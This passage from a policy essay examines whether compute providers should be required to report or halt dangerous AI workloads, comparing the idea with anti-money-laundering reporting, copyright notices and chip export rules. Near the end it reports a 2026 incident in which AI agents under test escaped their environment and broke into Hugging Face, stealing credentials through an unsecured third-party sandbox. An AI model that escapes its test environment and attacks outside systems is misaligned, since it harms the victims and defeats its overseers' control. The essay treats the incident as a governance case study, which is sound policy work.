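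As evidence, Takáts points out that American banks' filings rose by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004, as fines increased. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN warned that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". This fits the model, but national totals can't show that the extra reports caused the decline, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

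Better data from Italy gives more favourable results. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts, whose model also predicts that stronger enforcement helps up to a point, and it suggests that the Italian banks had not reached that point.

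The model applies more to reporting than to halting. An unnecessary report costs a provider very little, while an unnecessary halt could cost it millions of dollars in rent. A heavy penalty for missing a dangerous workload would therefore lead to excessive reporting long before it led to excessive halts. The model also assumes that a bank can't tell the government everything it knows in a short report, but a cloud company with twenty very large AI customers could send a detailed file on each, and officials would have time to read them.

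### Holding a transaction while officials decide

Under British law, a bank that suspects it is about to handle criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a *defence against money laundering*, often called consent, instead of deciding alone whether to proceed. The request must describe the money, the reasons for suspicion and exactly what the bank plans to do. The bank holds the transaction while it waits, and it may commit an offence by telling the customer why.

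The Home Office's *DAML (Defence Against Money Laundering Suspicious Activity Reports) Review* (2023) explains that officials have seven working days to answer a bank's request, and that the bank may assume consent if they don't. According to FD Capital's *DAML requests in practice*, a refusal starts a further 31-day hold, during which investigators can ask a court to freeze the money. Courts can also extend the hold.

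Consent from the National Crime Agency protects the bank from prosecution for a money-laundering offence, but the agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) says that consent is not permission or approval. The bank can still refuse the transaction, and the agency has not certified that the money is clean. A similar rule could protect a compute provider that waited for an official answer, while leaving it free to end the customer's contract on its own judgement.

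The British authorities received 57,666 requests in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The requests led to 2,048 freezing orders and similar measures, about one for every 28 requests, and denied suspected criminals £382.6 million. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that officials took an average of 2.8 days to decide and that one request accounted for more than £103 million of the total.

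Most requests still delay transactions that officials let through. In the year to March 2024, officials refused about 5% of requests and later granted consent in 906 of those cases, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report*. The agency says this was mainly because investigators had used the extra time to look into more cases. That is a reasonable use of a temporary hold, but hundreds of customers waited more than seven working days before officials released their money.

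Many requests also involved very small sums. The Home Office estimated in 2023 that about 24,000 requests a year came from firms that were dropping a customer and wanted to return less than £1,000. The government then exempted such payments and raised the threshold for ordinary transactions from £250 to £1,000, and later to £3,000. Requests fell from a peak of about 105,000 in the year to March 2021. The share of requests that led to action against assets rose from under 2% in 2019–20 to about 3.6% in 2024–25, although the police and other agencies had also hired nearly 400 extra staff.

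A compute provider could use this procedure most easily before a workload starts. If a new customer ordered 40,000 chips and gave a suspicious explanation, the provider could delay delivery and ask an authority what to do. A running job is harder to hold. In the earlier example, a week's halt cost $470 million in rent and losses to the developer and its users, so 2.8 days would cost about $188 million. The provider also couldn't keep the hold secret, because the developer would notice within seconds that its machines had stopped.

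Legislators would have to decide what happens if the authority doesn't reply. Letting the workload continue could be disastrous if the warning was right, but keeping it halted would let an understaffed office put a developer out of business by failing to reply. An office that received 50 requests a year could afford a staffed night desk and meet a short deadline. Officials would also need a legal ground for refusing consent. According to older guidance in the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *SARs regime good practice FAQ*, officials handling money-laundering reports should usually refuse only when a criminal investigation aimed at freezing the assets is under way or likely. Training a dangerous model is usually legal, so in an AI case there would often be no such investigation to justify a refusal.

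### Copyright notices

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied the accuracy of notices sent under the American copyright safe harbour. They took a random sample from about 108 million removal requests, most of them sent by automated systems to Google's search engine, and compared the targeted material with the work the sender claimed to own.

In 4.2% of requests, the material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the whole set. In 28.4%, features such as a possible right to use the work or a badly completed notice raised clear questions about the request's validity. These figures cover requests, not removals, since a host can reject a request. But some hosts told the researchers that they removed material even when they doubted a notice, because they feared liability. Users rarely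 objected formally.

There would be far fewer warnings about AI, and people would probably write most of them by hand. But copyright complaints are relatively easy to check, because a host can compare the two works. If 4% of them still name the wrong work, a strict duty to halt a workload on any properly completed notice looks dangerous. A provider required at least to check the account number and ask the customer for an explanation could catch the most obvious errors.

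Newer European data shows the scale of removals better than their accuracy. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send the reasons for their moderation decisions to a public database. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million entries that eight large social media companies submitted in the database's first 100 days, and found many inconsistencies, especially in X's entries. Each entry gives the company's own reason, so it can't show whether the decision was correct. Companies that only rent out machines don't have to submit entries, although as hosts they must generally give affected customers their reasons.

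### One-hour removal orders

Since June 2022, a national authority in the EU has been able to order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour. The order must give the exact web address and explain why the material is unlawful. The authority normally has to explain the procedure to a host at least 12 hours before sending that host its first order. Each host must have a contact point for orders and keep removed material for six months in case a court or the authority reverses the decision. A host that persistently disobeys can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

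The European Commission reported that six countries had issued at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023, and that hosts acted quickly on most of them. So a duty to obey orders within a very short deadline can work, at least when a host knows exactly what to remove and whom to contact. Cloud providers can already suspend a named account in minutes, so a one-hour deadline would be realistic for them too.

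But the hour starts only when the host receives the order. Officials must first find the material and decide that it is unlawful. They can usually decide by watching the video or reading the post, but judging a model's ability to help with a pathogen could take specialists weeks. The EU rules also exclude most cloud infrastructure, partly because a company that rents out machines may be unable to remove one file without disconnecting a whole service.

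### Reporting without searching

American law requires online companies to report the child sexual abuse images they find, but does not require them to search for such images. Many search voluntarily, by comparing a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. The national clearing house that collects the reports received about 20.5 million in 2024.

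The number of reports a company makes depends greatly on how hard it searches. In 2023, Facebook made about 17.8 million reports and Apple made 267. Their services differ, and Apple encrypts more of its users' data, but the gap is still enormous. A similar rule for compute providers would respect confidentiality, but it would probably produce many reports from companies that chose to search and almost none from the rest.

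More reports don't necessarily lead to more rescues or arrests. Researchers at Stanford University found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many companies left out important details. In Takáts's model, excessive penalties would cause this problem, but these companies reported huge numbers of images without any legal duty to search for them. Even if penalties were light, an authority that received reports about AI workloads would need a standard form with the account, the number of chips and the evidence of danger.

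### How far the comparison holds

Large AI developers are much easier to supervise individually than bank customers. The British authorities receive about 230 consent requests per working day, whereas a regulator of very large training runs might deal with a few dozen customers a year. The regulator could assign a specialist to each customer and learn what is normal for them. This advantage disappears for small workloads, where a cloud company's customers are as numerous and varied as a bank's.

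Mistakes by compute providers, however, can do far more harm. If a bank wrongly delays a payment, the customer may miss a bill, and if a web host wrongly removes a video, the owner can usually put it back. Wrongly halting a leading developer's inference could interrupt thousands of businesses. An error rate that society tolerates for copyright notices would therefore be unacceptable for halting large AI customers' workloads.

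Banks and web hosts can also compare names or images with official lists. A compute provider can check whether a customer is under sanctions, but no authority keeps a list of dangerous models. Even if one listed their exact fingerprints, customers could easily evade a match, because a little extra training changes a model's weights and therefore its fingerprint. A managed model service might use such a list to recognise an unaltered copy of a stolen model, but could not use it to identify a new model with dangerous abilities.

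Timing is another problem. Money launderers usually repeat themselves, so a bank can learn from months of transactions, and a report filed after 30 days may still help convict someone. But the first clear sign that an AI model is dangerous could be the harm itself. Banks can also learn what laundering looks like from decades of convictions, while compute providers have almost no confirmed cases of catastrophic AI misuse to learn from.

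### Whether clouds should be regulated like banks

Egan and Heim think banking is a good starting point for rules on compute providers. Their scheme would make providers verify the owners of very large customers, watch for unexpected changes in usage, and report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs could include an unclear source of funding or an order for far more computing power than today's leading models need. They expect a lighter burden than in banking because the scheme would affect few customers and the providers are large companies.

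Interconnected adds that the biggest cloud companies already serve banks and know how to meet demanding audit rules. It gives more weight to who the customer is than to how much computing power the customer uses, since a terrorist group running even a tiny workload should interest a regulator. A provider can meet most of a requirement to vet customers by checking lists and investigating suspicious new ones.

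Critics of the banking rules were not writing about cloud providers, but their objections give reasons for caution. The Bank Policy Institute considers the American system outdated and poorly matched to what investigators need. The Cato Institute objects on privacy grounds that officials searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in a year without warrants. Egan and Heim themselves cite an estimate that American financial companies spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They also warn that customers could divide a training project into pieces below the reporting threshold, as some people split cash deposits to stay below $10,000.

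The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Egan and Heim mainly want to copy identity checks, usage records and list-based refusals, which work fairly well and cost relatively little. The critics' best evidence concerns the mass reporting of vague suspicions. A law that told compute providers to report anything "suspicious" about AI would copy the weakest part of the banking system, and providers would know even less than banks do about what counts as suspicious.

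In April 2026, the American agency FinCEN also proposed what it called a fundamental reform of banks' anti-laundering programmes. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), regulators would judge banks more by how effective their programmes are, and would concentrate on serious or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones.

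## Loss of business to less careful providers

A bank that turns away a suspicious customer knows that other banks have to follow the same rules, but a compute provider that halts a suspicious workload may have rivals that no such rule covers. Opponents of a halting duty therefore predict that a careful provider will lose customers, including honest ones who fear inspection. They also predict that the dangerous workload will continue on another provider's machines, so society will gain nothing.

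Other disputes partly support both predictions. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks after AWS cut it off in 2021, and the Israeli military unit that lost its Microsoft storage in 2025 reportedly planned to move to AWS. But neither customer was training an AI model, and a social network is much easier to move to a new host than a job that needs thousands of linked chips.

### Two providers and one doubtful customer

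Suppose a country has only two compute providers, Alpha and Beta. A customer wants to train a model that both think may be dangerous, and will pay $30 million in rent to whichever serves it. The machines would otherwise stand idle, so nearly all of the rent would be profit. If both companies offer to serve the customer, each has an even chance of winning the contract, so each company's expected gain is about $15 million.

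| | Beta serves | Beta refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha serves** | Each expects $15 million, and the workload runs | Alpha earns $30 million, and the workload runs |
| **Alpha refuses** | Beta earns $30 million, and the workload runs | Neither earns anything, and the workload doesn't run |

Alpha makes more money by serving the customer, whether or not Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. If Alpha refuses alone, it gives up $15 million and the workload runs anyway.

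Even a provider that wants to prevent the harm may take the contract because it doesn't trust its competitor to refuse. Suppose Alpha would give up $40 million to stop the workload, but can stop it only if Beta also refuses. If *q* is the probability that Beta will refuse, then refusing is worth 40*q* to Alpha (in millions of dollars), while serving is worth 30*q* + 15(1 − *q*). Refusing is better for Alpha only when *q* is above 60%.

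If the duty binds only Alpha, Beta collects the $30 million, as opponents predict. A duty on both companies works if each expects to lose more than $30 million in penalties by serving the customer, because both then refuse. If the regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $60 million. SB 1047's $50,000 fine for a first violation would have made no difference here. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal set a maximum penalty of twice the value of the transaction, which would have deterred a provider that saw a more than 50% chance of receiving it. A smaller penalty could still help a conscientious provider by making it more confident that its rival will refuse.

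Alpha's refusal can prevent some harm even if Beta has no duty to halt workloads. If four in ten halted customers fail to find machines elsewhere, halting prevents 40% of the harm their workloads would have done. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) lists several obstacles to switching: large datasets take a long time to move, providers charge fees for moving data out, and their software interfaces differ.

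These obstacles are smaller for AI weights than for most business systems. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 27 minutes. A petabyte of training data would take more than nine days. A provider that warns the customer a day before halting a workload may therefore lose control of the weights.

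### Where the customer could go

If an H100 chip rents for $3 an hour, $30 million is enough to rent about 4,600 of them for 90 days. A customer looking for that many has four main options.

*Another large cloud* is the obvious choice for a halted customer. Ramzanali reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2024 and operated about six in ten of the world's AI data centres. Synergy Research Group, which supplied the market-share estimate, put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% in the third quarter of 2025. These are shares of all cloud revenue, much of which comes from storage and ordinary business software. All three companies are American, so a single federal law could cover them, and a customer halted by one could not then escape the duty by moving to another.

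*Small specialist clouds* are more of a problem, because legislators tend to exempt small companies. SB 1047 covered only clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A customer that needed 4,600 chips could have gone to a company with a cluster of 20,000, and section 22604 would not have applied. A size threshold makes sense for duties that require specialist staff, but a company with 500 chips can obey an order to suspend a named account as easily as Amazon can. A duty to obey such orders could therefore apply to providers of every size, which would keep customers from avoiding it by moving to a smaller provider and would add little burden.

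*Providers abroad* have less capacity than American ones, but still a great deal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset in early 2025, and China 15%. For data centres of all kinds, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, expect capacity at the end of 2026 to look like this:

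| Region | Capacity in gigawatts |
|---|---|
| United States | 56 |
| China | More than 24 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | About 15 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | About 14 |
| Latin America | About 2 |

On these figures, about half of the world's data centre capacity is outside the United States, but that half may be much less suitable for AI. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins surveyed six large cloud companies for *Compute North vs. Compute South* and found 101 cloud regions (groups of connected data centres) that offered AI chips. China had 27 of these regions and the United States had 22, but eight of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the leading chip, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. The survey didn't count the chips in each region and is now three years old, so it is better evidence of how unevenly the best chips spread than of where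 they are today.

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest data centres, gives a more current comparison. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its power capacity from satellite images of cooling equipment, and which chips it held from sales records. They concluded that it had computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

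The small percentage can be misleading. At 34% of peak speed, 81,000 H100-equivalents would reach SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 42 days. Epoch AI, which published Cottier and Bye's analysis, lists a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents as the largest in the world in August 2024. A developer that moved its work to Horinger would therefore have roughly as much computing power as the largest site had two years ago. It would be at a serious disadvantage in training a new leading model, but it could still train a very capable one. The customer in the example needs only about 6% of the site.

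That customer may not be able to get in. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei cannot yet spare chips for export. Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Its main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. A careless provider in a third country would therefore probably have to use American-designed chips, which gives the US government some influence over it.

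The customer's last option is to build its own data centre, which is mostly unattractive. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, 4,600 H100-equivalents would cost about $363 million, about twelve times the rent. This is only a rough guide, because American chips and buildings cost different amounts. A leading developer can afford to build, and someone who needs eight chips can buy a server, so owning hardware is mainly an option for the very largest and very smallest workloads.

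### When chips are scarce

Both parts of the objection are weaker when chips are scarce. Alpha lost $30 million in the example only because its machines would otherwise have stood idle. If it has a waiting list and can rent the same chips to somebody else after nine days, refusing a 90-day contract costs it $3 million, and an expected penalty slightly above that would be enough to make it refuse. The customer it turned away would also struggle to find thousands of linked chips elsewhere.

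Chips were scarce at the end of 2026. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports that Amazon had also sold "a good chunk" of its capacity for 2028. The claim doesn't cover EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, including some with AI chips, so a customer with a credit card might still find capacity there.

Legislators shouldn't rely on the compute shortage for long, because cloud companies are building quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If supply overtakes demand, providers will have idle machines and will be more tempted to accept questionable customers. Even during a shortage, the provider with spare machines may be the one that other customers have avoided, and it will need the revenue most.

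Scarcity also makes wrongful halts more harmful. An innocent developer that loses 4,600 chips in a sold-out market may have to wait months for replacements, whereas it could restart within days if chips were plentiful. A shortage therefore strengthens the case for a quick appeal, while also making a halting duty more effective against a dangerous customer.

### Resellers and foreign branches

A customer shouldn't be able to escape a halting duty by renting an American company's machines in Dublin instead of Virginia. Congress could apply the duty to American providers and every subsidiary they control, much as American sanctions on Iran already cover American companies' foreign subsidiaries. A provider might then receive conflicting orders, for example from an American agency to halt a workload and from an Irish court to restore it. The law would need a procedure for such conflicts and an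 exception where the host country's law forbids the halt.

Resellers create a different problem, which the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal tried to address. If a reseller rents 10,000 chips from Alpha and divides them among 50 customers, Alpha may see only one account. If ordered to stop one customer, Alpha would then need the reseller's help or have to cut off all 50. Alpha could solve most of this by contract, requiring each reseller to record which customer uses which machines, answer urgent calls at any hour and impose the same terms on anyone it resells to. A reseller that failed to stop the named customer within a set time, such as an hour, would lose its whole account. That would hurt the other 49 customers, but they could ask about the reseller's record before signing up.

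### Controls on remote access to chips

American export law long treated renting out a chip differently from shipping it. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, decided in 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014. A company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could therefore often rent one in a third country.

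The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying statute to let the government extend existing export controls to remote access if using the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China’s Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). A Senate version, S. 3519, has sponsors from both parties. The bill was still pending in June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported only that it had passed the House. The bill does not appear to be law, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate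 passes it first.

The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, is milder. It would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This might reassure a provider worried about breaking a confidentiality promise, but it would not solve Alpha's problem, because Beta could still keep the customer by choosing not to report it.

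Senator McCormick's office (2025), promoting the Senate bill, said that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no authority to require a licence for remote access to chips. The department acted before Congress did. Its November 2026 licensing rule for data centres that serve companies from China and other embargoed countries partly avoids this problem by regulating the chips instead of their rental.

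Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes three features that would also be useful in a halting law:

- The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several connected buildings.
- It covers later changes of use, for example when a data centre that had been serving local firms begins renting the same chips to a restricted customer.
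- It still applies when a manufacturer has built the American chips into foreign-made equipment.

The rule also requires data centres and exporters to find out who their customers are through "robust due diligence", including on indirect owners (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Crowell & Moring warned in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) that the House bill could significantly disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly twenty years has assumed that renting out computing power is not an export.

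Enforcement can still be slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News reports that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that a criminal inquiry was still going on in November 2026. In two years, a customer could have completed eight consecutive 90-day training runs. Export rules may eventually punish a careless provider, but they work too slowly to stop a single workload.

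### Making chip exports depend on a halting duty

The United States could go further and allow large exports of chips only to data centres that accept a duty to halt dangerous workloads. A licence might require the operator to maintain a working off switch, obey halt orders from a named authority and impose the same terms on resellers. An operator that violated the licence would keep the chips it already had but get no more. The largest sites are doubling in size every seven months, so an operator without new chips would soon fall behind.

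The US has already attached conditions to what buyers do with their chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let some buyers receive chips without a licence if they certified that they wouldn't transfer them outside a list of 18 destinations, "including through the provision of Infrastructure-as-a-Service", as quoted by JD Supra. But such conditions are fragile. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A foreign company would consider that history when deciding whether to build an expensive compliance system.

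Other countries' willingness to accept a halting condition would depend mostly on who gave the orders. Few governments would want an official in Washington to be able to switch off a hospital's AI system in Kuala Lumpur or Berlin, and the condition could drive them to other suppliers as soon as any had chips to sell. They would find it easier to accept a condition under which the host country's own authority gave the orders and foreign governments could send it urgent requests through an agreed procedure.

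Requiring countries to have a halting law before they can buy advanced American chips would have little influence over China, because the United States already refuses to sell China its most advanced chips. Chinese providers would join such a scheme only if the Chinese government saw an advantage in it, perhaps because a dangerous model could harm China as well.

### An international standard

Countries that worry about losing business to each other could adopt the duty together. They already coordinate rules against money laundering through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989. The FATF writes common standards, reviews how well each country applies them and publishes lists of those that fall short. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere respond to a listing by taking more precautions with customers from that country, or avoiding them. In a 2021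 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being placed on the FATF's "grey list" reduces capital flows into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries, not companies, and members could refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries or to import products from them that relied on AI. A halting duty could be one of the conditions for certification. Beta would then gain little by moving to an uncertified country, because it would have trouble buying chips and its customers would have trouble selling their products.

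Fewer countries would need to agree on rules for AI computing than on rules for banking. Almost every country has banks, but only 30 had AI chips in a large public cloud when Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted. An agreement among a dozen governments could cover most of the capacity for very large workloads. Lehdonvirta and colleagues also argue that countries with computing infrastructure on their own territory are better placed to regulate AI, since laws about machines abroad are hard to enforce and other states may contest them.

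The FATF's record also suggests that patience would be needed. It reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to make them work in practice. A country could similarly pass a halting law to obtain its certificate and then fail to answer emergency calls. Test halts of dummy accounts, with foreign inspectors present, would make this harder to hide. These tests would show whether providers obey a halt order, but not whether a government would issue one against its country's leading developer.

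### The right to compute

Some American states have instead moved to limit regulation of computing. Under Montana's Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212), signed in April 2025, any government restriction on people's ability to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. American courts use this test for laws that infringe fundamental rights. The act also requires companies that let AI systems control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an organisation of mostly conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar model bill.

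Supporters see a computer as property and a means of expression, like a printing press. They worry that officials who can't define dangerous AI precisely will restrict much harmless work to be safe, and they want the government to justify each restriction before it takes effect. They also hope to attract data centres and technology companies. The argument about vague definitions has some merit, since American law has no agreed test for a dangerous workload and training a dangerous model is usually a lawful purpose.

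A carefully drafted duty to obey halt orders could probably survive Montana's test. An order against one account, supported by evidence that the customer's model could help someone cause an epidemic, serves an obvious public interest and affects nobody else. A requirement to search every customer's workload would be much harder to describe as narrowly tailored. The act restricts governments, so it doesn't prevent a cloud company from suspending a customer under its own contract. A valid federal law would override the act.

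These laws therefore matter most if the duty to halt is left to individual states. If California adopted one and Montana didn't, a provider could put its machines in Montana and advertise that it has no such duty. California could still regulate companies that do business in the state, but it might not be able to regulate a provider with no customers there. Supporters of right-to-compute laws would call this healthy competition between states, but those who favor a duty to halt would see a reason for Congress to act.

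### Whether the duty would favour the largest clouds

A duty that applied equally to every provider could still harm small ones. Suppose that assessing notices properly takes a team of 20 people, which costs $5 million a year. A company with $100 billion in cloud revenue would spend 0.005% of it on the team, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. The small company would have to raise its prices, leave the business or sell itself to a larger one.

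The cloud market is already quite concentrated. The three largest providers have a two-thirds share, which Ramzanali compares with 35% for the top three American banks, 63% for the top three airlines and 68% for the top three fixed broadband companies. He supports know-your-customer rules for clouds as part of a package that would also increase competition by separating cloud companies from their parents' other businesses, requiring them to treat customers neutrally and making it easier to move data between clouds.

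Letting customers switch clouds easily gets honest businesses a better price, but it partly conflicts with a halting duty because a halted developer can also restart sooner. A neutrality rule would complement the duty by giving customers grounds to complain if a provider used safety as an excuse to cut off a competitor.

Most of the cost to small providers comes from having to judge whether a workload is dangerous. Maintaining an off switch and obeying orders requires little more than a tested procedure and someone to answer the phone, and small providers could share an answering service. A notice duty could let companies below a certain size forward warnings to a public authority instead of assessing them, as long as they preserved the evidence and could suspend the account when the authority replied. Customers with suspicious workloads would then have less reason to seek out small providers.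 Small providers wouldn't need 20 specialists, but the authority would, and taxpayers or a levy on the whole industry would have to pay for them.

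## How each duty works in four hard cases

An authority that receives warnings about AI workloads could take a week over some of them, but would be too late for others within an hour. The best duty depends on how much time there is, how good the evidence is, and how many innocent people rely on the machines. These differ greatly between four cases:

- a customer appears to be training a very large model without filing a report that the law requires;
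- the victim of a cyberattack tells a provider that AI agents on its machines are responsible;
- a customer with a false identity is running stolen model weights;
- officials conclude that a widely used model is dangerous while hospitals and businesses depend on it.

A capability duty has the same effect in all four, because it never requires a halt. The other duties lead to different results.

| Case | Order duty | Notice duty | Monitoring duty |
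|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported training run | Halt if ordered | Ask the developer for proof of the report | Find the run in billing records |
| Attack from rented machines | Wait for an order, which may come too late | Compare the victim's evidence with traffic logs, then act | Watch for attacks leaving the data centre |
| Stolen weights | Halt the named account | Check the customer's identity | Verify every customer, and perhaps search for the weights |
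| Dangerous popular model | Disable the model or cut off the developer | Decide whether the warning justifies harming its users | Test hosted models for dangerous behaviour |

### An unreported training run

Suppose a law requires developers to notify an authority before they use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A customer is running one job on 40,000 H100 chips and hasn't notified the authority. The provider knows about the chips from its invoices but can't tell whether the customer gave notice. The authority knows it hasn't received notice but can't see the chips. Either could discover the problem by calling the other.

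The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as a report filed under its parent company's name. There is time to ask, because a job of that size would take about 86 days to pass the threshold.

An order duty does little here unless somebody tells the authority about the chips. A strict notice duty goes too far, because the provider would have to stop the job over an accusation of missing paperwork. Monitoring works unusually well, since the provider needs only its billing and network records, but the findings justify questioning the developer rather than halting the job immediately.

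A halt would stop the developer from finishing a model that might be harmless but that nobody outside the company has assessed. At $3 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost $120,000 an hour, or about $2.9 million a day. Few outsiders would suffer, because an unfinished model has no users. So the provider could refuse the customer more chips, set a deadline for an answer, and halt the job if the deadline passed. The main risk in waiting is that a model can become dangerous before it reaches the legal threshold.

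### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines, and the agents then stole passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. They worked from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code).

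Hugging Face published this account on July 16 without knowing whose agents they were, and OpenAI identified them as its own five days later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* explains that OpenAI had removed the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills, and that the models escaped the test environment to look for the answers on Hugging Face. CTech dates the intrusion to July 11–13 and reports that the two companies first communicated about it around July 20. The evaluator METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

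Some of the attack came through Modal, a compute provider. One of Modal's customers had published an access point that let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes without a password, and the agents used it. Modal told Axios that its own platform "was not compromised in any way" (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026).

So each company had a different part of the information. Hugging Face could see the attack, Modal could match sandboxes to a customer, and only OpenAI could recognise the models, while the Modal customer may have known nothing.

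A notice duty fits this case better than the other three duties. If Hugging Face had sent Modal the addresses and times of the hostile connections on Saturday, July 11, Modal could have compared them with its own traffic logs in minutes, without reading the customer's code, assessing a model's abilities or even knowing that AI was involved. Hugging Face did report the attack to law enforcement, but a court would have had to move very fast to issue an order before Monday.

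A monitoring duty fits less well. Modal sells sandboxes for running code, so thousands of short jobs are normal there. It could look for outgoing traffic typical of hacking, but uploading a malicious dataset to a public website can look much like uploading a harmless one.

Cutting off the sandboxes would have taken away one of the agents' bases, but it would also have stopped the Modal customer's application from working. It might not have ended the attack, because the agents' control system could move between public services. The damage was limited, though other agents might do more. According to Fortune (2026), most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and they ran every destructive command to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result.

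Stopping the attack at its source required halting the models. OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, so another compute provider was probably running them and had no sign that they were attacking anyone. Hugging Face couldn't have warned that provider, because it didn't know whose models they were. A notice duty therefore works for the machines an attack visibly comes from, but may not help with the machines running the model.

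Victims also need time to collect evidence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to an open Chinese model on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A smaller company might not have been able to produce a convincing notice until the attack was over.

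### Stolen weights and a false name

Suppose a thief copies a developer's weights, opens a cloud account with forged documents and rents eight chips. The developer notices a website selling cheap access to a model that behaves suspiciously like its own, and traces the site's internet address to a compute provider. The provider can match the address to an account, but it usually can't see which model is running on a raw machine.

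The provider can still check the customer's identity, and a notice duty could require it to. If the company named on the account doesn't exist, or says it never opened one, the provider has good grounds to suspend the account without proving that the weights are stolen. An order duty also works once the developer knows which account to name and has persuaded a court, but the thief keeps using the model until then.

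Under a monitoring duty, the provider could verify customers' identities before renting them machines, which would stop careless thieves but not those with good forgeries. Searching the memory of customers' machines for the stolen weights would be far more intrusive. It would also fail if the thief used confidential computing or had trained the model a little further.

The provider lacks information in this case, and its incentives matter less than in the other cases. At $3 per chip-hour, eight chips bring in $576 a day, so the provider loses little by suspending the account.

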